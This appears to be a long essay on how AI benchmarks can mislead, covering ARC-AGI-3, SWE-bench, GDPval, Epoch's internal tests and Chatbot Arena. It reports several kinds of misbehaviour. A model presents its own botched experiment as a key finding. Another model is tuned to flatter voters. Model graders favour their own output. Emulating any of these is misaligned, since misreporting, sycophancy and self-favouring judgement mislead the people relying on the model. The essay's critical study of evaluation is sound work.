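Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

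If a model gets each step right with independent probability p = 0.99, its chance of completing a task without error falls to one half at about H = 69 steps. With p = 0.999, H is about 693. On long tasks, a small change in p can therefore look like a sudden new ability or a collapse.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results. An error rate of 1.7% per move would put the median first error at about move 40, which matches the eight-disk results. But a model with that error rate would solve only 59% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its error rate per move must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

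Sinha and colleagues found that errors can become more frequent even when the steps do not get harder. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or knowledge from training. Even the best open model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns when it did not reason first. Accuracy fell further when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the model's earlier answers. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in one response.

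#### The reruns

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so the length of the answer can't have been the only cause.

The River Crossing tests used only puzzles with a solution. A boat that holds four can get any number of pairs across, while a boat that holds three can get at most five pairs across. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That solution is long but simple, because one pair can ferry each of the others across in turn. The model had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

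In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) used software to track the disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and block illegal moves. Even with this help, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed on puzzles with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, often because they got stuck in loops. Tracking the disks was evidently not their only difficulty. However, the researchers ran each test only once and used the versions of the models without extended reasoning.

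The most informative rerun, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), gave newer models the winning strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. The models were nearly always right on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. Voting among repeated answers could not fix these moves, because the same wrong answer kept winning. The paper's method, also called LEAD, asked the model to predict several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, then combined the overlapping predictions.

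| Checkers of each colour | Moves | GPT-5.2 with voting | GPT-5.2 with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 did far better with 16 checkers than with 15, so the length of the solution can't explain its failures. Different models also had trouble with different moves. Most of the failures therefore didn't come from random slips or a general inability to follow the strategy.

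The original experiment shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions. It is weaker evidence that they could not find a general method, because if that were the problem, supplying the method should have helped. Planning may still be the main problem in other tasks. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that models choosing one action at a time made short-sighted early decisions and rarely recovered. Looking ahead helped in that study too, so such an improvement does not by itself show whether a model failed at planning or execution. Pushkin and Abbé could separate the two because they had already supplied the plan.

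### Three error patterns in ARC-AGI-3

When a task has many steps, a designer can also examine what the model did before it failed. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described the errors in 160 runs by two models that had scored below 1% on the benchmark. The benchmark's games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each game and had AI coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. People then checked the findings.

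The most common error was to identify what an action did but not its role in the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured paint. Reproducing the target picture required turning the container to the right angle before dipping it in the paint, but the model never combined the two actions in this way.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as a version of Breakout, in which a player hits bricks with a ball.

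In the third pattern, a model completed a level without understanding why its actions worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, which was good enough for such a simple level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects, but Opus kept clicking on targets because its first success seemed to confirm the theory. A benchmark that counted only completed levels would have counted the first level as progress despite this misunderstanding.

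Opus tended to commit early to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but did not settle on a plan. ARC Prize attributes GPT-5.5's failure to settle to difficulty in reducing observations to a compact theory. Another possible explanation is that its harness discarded its earlier reasoning, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a record of why it rejected an idea such as Tetris, a model may well consider it again.

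The newest models do not fit these patterns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model built useful working models of games with unfamiliar mechanics and kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own.

### Can a model's stated reasoning explain its error?

ARC Prize's analysis depends on what the models wrote about their own play, which may not reflect what caused their actions. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize analysed runs in a special mode that prompted it to describe its thinking. The official score came from other runs, and the prompt may have changed how the model played.

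The written reasoning can also be ambiguous. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5 as writing that the game "could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top". According to the article, this assumption ended any chance of progress. But the quoted sentence presents Breakout as one possibility among several, so only the moves that followed can show whether the model acted on it.

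Other evidence from 2026 gives more reason for caution. Nezhurina and colleagues found that ordinary language models often defended wrong answers to the Alice problem with confident, plausible explanations. In *AuDiR*, the researchers asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to state the rules behind the audio questions, then compared its statements with its answers:

| Rule the model stated | Questions | Correct without help | Correct with the right rule |
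|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 58 | 20.7% | 32.8% |
| Different from the intended one | 36 | 55.6% | 47.2% |

The researchers do not treat a stated rule as proof of what caused an error, for several reasons. The model did better on questions where its stated rule differed from the intended one than on questions where its rule was merely incomplete. Replacing the different rule with the intended one slightly lowered its accuracy. Some of the different rules may also have been valid alternatives, and another copy of the same model graded the model's recall.

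Correct answers need the same scrutiny. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that models and people give for abstract puzzles with the rules the designers intended. It finds that accuracy can overstate how well a model grasps the intended idea, because the model may reach the right answer through a more superficial pattern.

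In long tasks, the first mistake is also hard to find. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses several language models to sort every mistake in failed agent runs into 88 categories. It distinguishes original mistakes from their consequences, since a false belief at step 5 can cause ten bad actions. The first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning in 46% of the failed runs, and the agents seldom noticed and corrected it. The exact share depends on which models do the sorting, so a designer should have people independently label a sample of the same runs.

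The designer can first check a stated explanation by applying it to the item. If a model's explanation is that it carried whenever a column reached nine, but its answer to the base-9 sum is 89, the explanation can't be right, because that rule gives 100. An explanation that does produce the model's answer may still be wrong, so the designer can test it by changing the supposed cause. For GPT-5.5, the designer could add to the instructions that the game is not Breakout. If the model then made progress in repeated runs, the false analogy had probably contributed to its failure. If it failed in the same way, the designer would have to look for another cause.

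## Do the scores match what human evaluators value?

Answers that pass deserve the same scrutiny as answers that fail, because a program can satisfy an automatic grader and still be one that nobody would use. Human judgement places three separate demands on a benchmark:

- People can solve the items.
- People agree with the grader about which answers are good.
- People would rather have the work of a model that scores higher.

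The table applies these demands to three benchmarks from earlier sections and to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects.

| Benchmark | Can people solve the items? | Do people agree with the grader? | Would people rather have the higher-scoring work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EsoLang-Bench | Yes, at least most of them | Probably, since each program must pass six tests | Hardly anyone needs a Brainfuck program |
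| Humanity's Last Exam | Only specialists can | Experts dispute about 15% of the answers | Unknown |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Nobody was known to have solved them at selection | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Yes, mathematicians want the proofs |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes, people wrote the original solutions | Often not | Only in part |

The Erdős conjectures show that a benchmark doesn't need human solutions if a proof checker can confirm the answers. EsoLang-Bench does well on the first two demands, but few people want the programs themselves, so its scores matter mainly as indirect evidence of a wider ability.

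### Code that passes its tests

In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a description of a bug or a missing feature and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Automatic tests check whether the patch works. In a real project, a maintainer would read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the main code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's automated grading with maintainers' judgments. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, to see how strict and inconsistent the reviews were.

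The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR adjusts the models' results:

adjusted score = share of problems with an accepted patch / 0.68

A model with accepted patches for 34% of the problems therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automatic scores were still 24 points higher on average than the adjusted scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

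The 68% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 47 patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points, which METR's error bars leave out. But even if the true figure were 55%, the gap would still be about 16 points, so the main finding would hold.

Maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had substantially more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did.

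An earlier METR study supported the same conclusion, but it covered only one model and 18 tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. Its tasks were also much larger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study.

Neither result shows that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. In the newer study, the models had one attempt each, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. Later models may do better.

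Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This seemed rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 problems. But those problems came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for such tests, so the error may be more common elsewhere. A designer can estimate both kinds of error by asking people to review random samples of passes and failures.

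### Blind comparisons of professional work

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations, relies mainly on human graders. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks that would take an expert about four to seven hours. Models and other experts then did the tasks, and a third group of experts graded the results without knowing which came from a model. Grading took about an hour per question.

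Human experts narrowly won the first comparison. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 later matched them, but that AI's economic effects remained muted.

One reason may be that a model can match experts in comparisons without being reliable. Suppose a model's work is slightly better than an expert's on half the tasks and unusable on the other half. Its win rate is 50%, but so is the win rate of a model whose work is always about as good as the expert's. An employer would much prefer the second model. A benchmark designer can distinguish the two by also asking graders whether they would accept each piece of work.

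The Remote Labor Index comes closer to this. It consists of projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, such as animations, architectural drawings and web apps. Human evaluators decide whether a model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. At about the same time, models nearly matched the experts on GDPval. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models complete substantially more of the index's projects.

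In both benchmarks, people judge models' work against professional work, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* explains that the index contains so much multimedia work because it includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking at them. A claim that a model works "at the level of a professional" should therefore specify the profession and the type of task.

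### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

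In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged the models' work against requirements they would apply to an employee's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that they could do 65% of the job.

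In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader using a list of requirements might give credit for running and writing up the experiment, even though the conclusion was worthless.

A model can have a high average score and still rarely finish a task to the required standard. If a task has 10 requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it will average 90% but meet all 10 only about 35% of the time. Designers should report both figures.

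*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November, including newer ones, and that none met its standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But both models scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) for Fable 5.2 and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra.

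The results may differ because most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade. In the October round, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgement. Two models that do equally well on clearly defined tasks could still differ widely on tasks that need judgement.

Chance is another possible explanation. If the November round also had about 11 equally weighted tasks, a model could gain a 17-point lead by perfectly completing two tasks that the other failed completely. The ranking also depends on the type of work tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they found it bad at software engineering. Epoch's result is therefore good evidence about which model Epoch should use, but weaker evidence for a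 law firm choosing a model.

Epoch also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

### How can a model win votes without being more useful?

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, so its scores directly reflect human preferences. But a vote only records which answer a user preferred after reading it, perhaps quickly, not whether the answer was correct or whether the user was still happy with it a week later.

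Besides gaining an advantage from testing many versions privately, developers can win votes by making answers more appealing without making them more accurate. A long answer looks thorough, and headings and bold text make it look well organised. Flattery also works, because people tend to like being told they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

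*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on the website gwern.net, also argues that votes measure popularity and ignore differences in taste. Suppose 60% of readers like rhyming poems and 40% like free verse. A model that always rhymes would win 60% of the votes against one that always writes free verse. A model that could write both, and asked readers which they preferred, might please nearly everyone, but it can't ask in a test with one prompt and one answer.

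### What style correction does

LMArena can adjust Chatbot Arena's ratings for style. In the ordinary system, the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, a and b. The corrected system adds a term for style. With length as the only feature, it is roughly:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c·d))

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their total length, and c measures how much voters favour longer answers. The system estimates c and the ratings together from all the votes. It can separate length from ability because the same model writes answers of different lengths to different prompts.

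Suppose A usually writes twice as much as B, so d is 1/3, and A wins 60% of the votes. The formula gives a 60% chance of winning when a − b + c·d is 0.41. If c is 0.9, length accounts for 0.30 of this and ability for the remaining 0.11. If the answers were equally long, we would expect A to win only about 53% of the votes.

LMArena's version of the correction also counts headings, bold text and lists. It can't correct for features that nobody has measured, such as flattery or a confident tone, so developers can use these to raise their scores instead.

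The correction can also remove too much. If longer answers often contain more useful information, voters have a good reason to prefer them, but the formula attributes the whole preference to style. A designer could measure the effect of style separately by showing voters the same content at different lengths and in different formats. Any preference for the longer version must then be due to style, and its size is a better guide to the correction than ordinary votes are.

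### Models as graders

Human grading is slow. At an hour per task, grading one model on GDPval's 220 public tasks takes about 220 hours, so many designers use a language model as the grader.

Researchers usually justify using a model as a grader by comparing its verdicts with human ones. OpenAI's experimental automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. If guessing gives about 50% agreement, the grader beat chance by about 16 points and the experts by about 21, so the grader's margin was only about three quarters of theirs.

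The type of error matters more than the number. Suppose a grader picks the better answer 80% of the time and its errors are random. If model A really is better on 60% of the tasks, the grader will prefer it on:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

The lead shrinks, but model A still comes first. A grader that makes fewer errors but consistently favours one model can put the wrong model first, and grading more tasks will not correct this.

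One such bias is a preference for the grader's own work. Hong found that models in Epoch's test preferred their own output to better human work. People had also judged the work in that test, so it is better evidence of bias than GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent preference for its own proofs in OpenProblemBench.

*My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024) includes a test that a model might pass without producing anything useful to people. A model has to turn ten film titles into emoji, and then the same model has to turn the emoji back into titles. It could succeed with emoji that only it can decode. Having another model or a person guess the films would better test whether the emoji make sense.

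Designers can reduce these biases in several ways. They can:

- remove the names of the models and show each pair of answers in both orders
- exclude a company's models from grading that company's work
- have people grade a random sample, and check whether the disagreements favour particular models
- give the grader narrow questions, such as whether a picture shows the American flag

Carlini used a model in this last way to check the output of a drawing program. People would nearly always agree on the answer to such a check, so this is much safer than asking a model which of two essays is better.

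### What if nobody agrees on a standard?

Human judgement is also harder to use with novel items. A newly invented game may have no experts, and people may disagree about what would make it good.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models’ Evaluations of Games*, compared human and model judgments of 121 board games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses. In one, played on a 10 × 10 board, four in a row wins and the second player places two pieces on their first turn. More than 450 people, about 20 for each game and question, predicted how the games would end and rated how much fun they would be, without playing them. The predictions show how fair people thought the games were. The researchers asked each model the same questions 20 times.

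The question about fairness often has a right answer. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result if both players made the best possible moves. They compared these estimates with each group's average predictions using R², which measures how much of the variation in one set of numbers is accounted for by the other, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Who made the predictions | R² with the result of best play |
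|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 0.38 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.62 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |

From GPT-4 to o3, OpenAI's models also came closer to people's predictions. GPT-5's predictions were further from people's than o3's were, but closer to best play. A benchmark that used people's answers as the key would therefore have scored GPT-5 lower than o3, even though GPT-5 was more accurate. But if a designer wants to know what beginners will think of a game, the beginners' predictions are the right standard, and o3 matched them better.

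Fun has no objective standard like the one best play provides. Collins and colleagues let people and models define fun however they wished, and for some games people's ratings formed two separate groups. In a 5 × 5 game where three in a row wins and the second player starts with two moves, some people expected to have fun and others did not. The average rating falls between the two groups and describes neither well. Most models failed to reproduce this split. More advanced models were mostly closer to people's ratings of fairness, but they were not consistently closer to people's ratings of fun.

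Nearly all the models' explanations for their ratings covered how challenging a game was, but the share that covered balance ranged from 48% for Llama 3.1 70B to 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A designer could learn more by asking people and models to rate balance, length and challenge separately. DiscoverPhysics similarly scores a model's explanation and predictions separately. Asking people again after they have played would also help, since a game may be more or less fun than they expected from its rules.

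Creative writing poses the same problem, and the essay on gwern.net suggests measuring variety instead of average appeal. Judging stories one at a time can't show that a model keeps writing the same story. The essay's suggestions include:

- **Free association:** ask a model for one word after another, and count the different words and the time until it repeats one.
- **The telephone game:** have a model expand a summary into a story, summarise the story, expand the new summary, and so on. The score is the number of rounds before two successive stories are the same.
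- **Shaggy dog stories:** ask for a story with no point, then ask other models what its moral is. If they all give the same moral, the writer has failed.

Scores like these are easy to game if they reward only variety, because random words are very varied. The essay's estimation test partly fixes this. A model has to give many ways to estimate a quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago, and the test scores variety only among answers that are within a factor of 100 of the truth. A writing test could likewise have readers remove bad stories before the rest are scored for variety. The readers would only have to agree on which stories are unacceptable, which is easier than agreeing on which is best.

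### Personal benchmarks or broad panels?

Another response to disagreement is to test whether a model is useful to one person. Carlini's benchmark has nearly 100 tests drawn from his own conversations with language models. They include making a Python function faster by rewriting it in C, turning English sentences into database queries, and finding the name of something hard to describe to a search engine. Most of the tests run the model's code and check what it does. Carlini uses simple prompts because that is how he would ask in practice.

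He only wants a correct answer, so he doesn't mind if a model memorised it. This makes the benchmark a good guide to which model he should use, even though it tests generalisation poorly. He says that it does not measure models' general capabilities.

A few of Carlini's tests do require something new, such as writing programs in an assembly language (a very basic kind of programming language) that he had just invented, or writing an interpreter for it. The models of early 2024 rarely succeeded at these. So questions that somebody really needed answered can be unfamiliar to a model even if nobody designed them to be. Carlini published his tests, however, and questions stay unfamiliar only if their author keeps them private.

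GDPval draws on many experts, so it depends less on one person's habits, and its tasks cover work that Carlini never does. But a panel's average may not describe what any particular user needs. Kan and colleagues also object to panels choosing subjects by each industry's share of the economy. They argue that a benchmark for the most advanced models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. That focus may suit an investor in AI better than a local government that wants help with its paperwork.

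Someone choosing a model can use a broad panel to find a few good candidates, then test those on their own work. Small differences on a personal benchmark mean little, since chance can easily put two equally good models 7 points apart on 100 tests. The user can learn more by reading the answers where the models disagree and deciding which they would accept.

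## What happened to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark built to resist gaming?

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to succeed two earlier benchmarks that developers had learned to prepare for. It combined many of the precautions described so far, including newly invented items, private sets, tests on people and a score that penalises brute force. At its release, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. The same model scored 62.7% when run with different software.

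### Why did ARC-AGI-1 and 2 weaken?

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 × 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change such as filling in every closed shape. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

The first version of the benchmark lasted about five years. In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program scored about 20% by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5% by training its model further during the test. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. People needed about 300 seconds to solve a typical puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version.

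Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose much faster. The best of 15,154 competition entries in 2025 scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). That December, ARC Prize (2025) reported a score of 37.6% for the best commercial model. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% by July 2026. Ten models in the same table scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test no longer distinguishes between them.

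Models had become better at reasoning, but ARC Prize believes that practice on look-alike puzzles also helped, whether or not developers intended it. The private puzzles were secret, but they were very similar in kind to the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report on the new benchmark, describes how a developer could exploit this:

1. Have a model invent more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and keep the solutions that a program confirms.
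3. Train the model on the reasoning behind those solutions.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

This can produce millions of puzzles, enough that many private puzzles could closely resemble ones in the training data. Fresh puzzles in the same style would not expose the problem, just as they would not expose other practice on the same type of task.

ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, with a prompt that didn't mention ARC or colours. Its reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. The model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training, but it could have picked up the colour code from public software or papers about ARC, and knowing the code isn't enough to solve a puzzle. The incident doesn't show whether Google trained the model on look-alike puzzles,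 or how much such training added to its score.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a more suggestive result from that year's competition. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A model that small can't have much general knowledge, so training aimed at this type of puzzle can evidently achieve a lot.

### How does ARC-AGI-3 work?

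Each item in ARC-AGI-3 is a small video game on a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours. The player has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided games that have a single rule and only get bigger.

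The games draw only on core knowledge, the basic ideas that nearly everyone has: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or have holes, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games' public names, such as "ls20", give no hint of what they are about.

The 135 games form three sets:

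| Set | Games | Who receives them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | To demonstrate the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Companies whose models ARC Prize tests | Official leaderboard |
| Private | 55 | A few trusted partners | Annual competition |

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has far more private games than public ones, and its designers gave the private games mostly different mechanics. A developer who generated thousands of games like the public ones would therefore be preparing for a somewhat different test. The designers also compared games using the compression test described earlier.

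To keep players from winning by luck, the designers used a program to explore the states a player could reach in each level and estimate how often random moves would win. They set the limit at 1 win in 10,000. The first level of ls20 exceeds it, at 1 in 355, but the designers accept some luck in tutorial levels. They also required that random play of up to a million moves not beat any later level.

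A trial contest in summer 2025 had shown why such checks matter. The winner, the research group Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. The runner-up built a map of the states it had visited. Both entries mainly searched for a winning sequence of actions.

### What did the human tests establish?

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people played each game. They had one attempt and no instructions. Each person received a fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they completed. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level.

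ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true of the people as a group. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, 145 of which (42%) were completed. All 10 players who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

Two successes are good evidence that a game can be completed and its rules discovered, since nobody is likely to complete six or more levels by luck, but they are weaker evidence of how a typical person would do. The LessWrong user momom2 accuses ARC Prize of choosing measures that guarantee high human scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's own records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. That estimate, unlike the two successes, allows a model to be compared with an ordinary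 person.

### The efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on how many actions it needs the first time it plays a game. All actions count, including those taken only to find out what happens, but thinking between actions does not affect the score.

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If there are two middle values, ARC Prize takes the higher one. For example, if four people needed 8, 9, 12 and 30 actions, the baseline is 12. At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best player's count instead, which would have given 9. It changed the rule in April because a lucky early choice could put one player far ahead on some levels.

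If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the model took, then:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

With a baseline of 10 actions, this gives:

| Actions by the model | (h/a)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.23 | 115% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

ARC Prize squared the score to separate efficient play more clearly from trial and error. Without the squaring, a model that took twice as many actions as the baseline would still earn 50%. momom2 objects that this makes the score nearly pass or fail, because a model earns very little for play well below the human standard and almost nothing extra for play above it.

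The technical report is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its formula caps h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows up to 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, match the text, because they square h/a first and then cap the result at 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels:

game score = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

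S₁ is the score for level 1, and so on. A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. Suppose a game has five levels, and a model matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 4, and fails level 5. Its game score is (1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 15, or about 37%. A game score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, which here is 10/15, or about 67%. The final result is the average of the game scores.

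A model can still make up for a slow level with fast ones. If it earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels of this game, it needs only 0.7 on the fifth to reach 100%, so it can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on that level. Under the formula in the technical report, it could have taken 68% more. ARC Prize therefore slightly overstates what a score of 100% means when it says the model matched the human baseline on every level.

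The technical report also limits each level to five times the human number of actions, after which the run ends. This saves money, and ARC Prize expects it to make a negligible difference, since a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4%. But a model that runs out of actions on level 2 can't play levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight in a five-level game, so the limit could greatly lower the score of a model that learns slowly at first and then plays well.

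### How did scores go from below 1% to 100%?

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between actions and condense long histories. The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
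|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores in the last three rows come from Faisal's account of ARC Prize's December report on the year. ARC Prize's results table doesn't label the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the difference from 81.2% implies it wasn't the standard one.

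News coverage often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and the 62.7% Astra scored on the same harness, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

ARC Prize tests each model only once per setting, so small differences between top scores mean little. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at high reasoning effort and 98.6% at maximum effort, but there is no reason to think the extra effort made it worse.

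#### The open competition

Entrants in the ARC-AGI-3 competition on Kaggle may prepare specifically for the benchmark, but their programs must run offline on limited hardware, and winners must publish their code. Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used an openly available Qwen model, compressed to fit on one graphics card. The agents tested ideas about a game in short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. They did not train on the test games. Frieder attributes the score to many small improvements rather than one breakthrough.

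The open entries scored about as well as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the standard harness, though on different games and with much more preparation. They scored well below the best commercial results with a Provider Adapter.

Yi-Chia Chen was the clear winner of the older ARC-AGI-2 track, scoring 91.25% on its hidden puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports this result. The previous year's winning score was 24%.

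### Which harness gives the right score?

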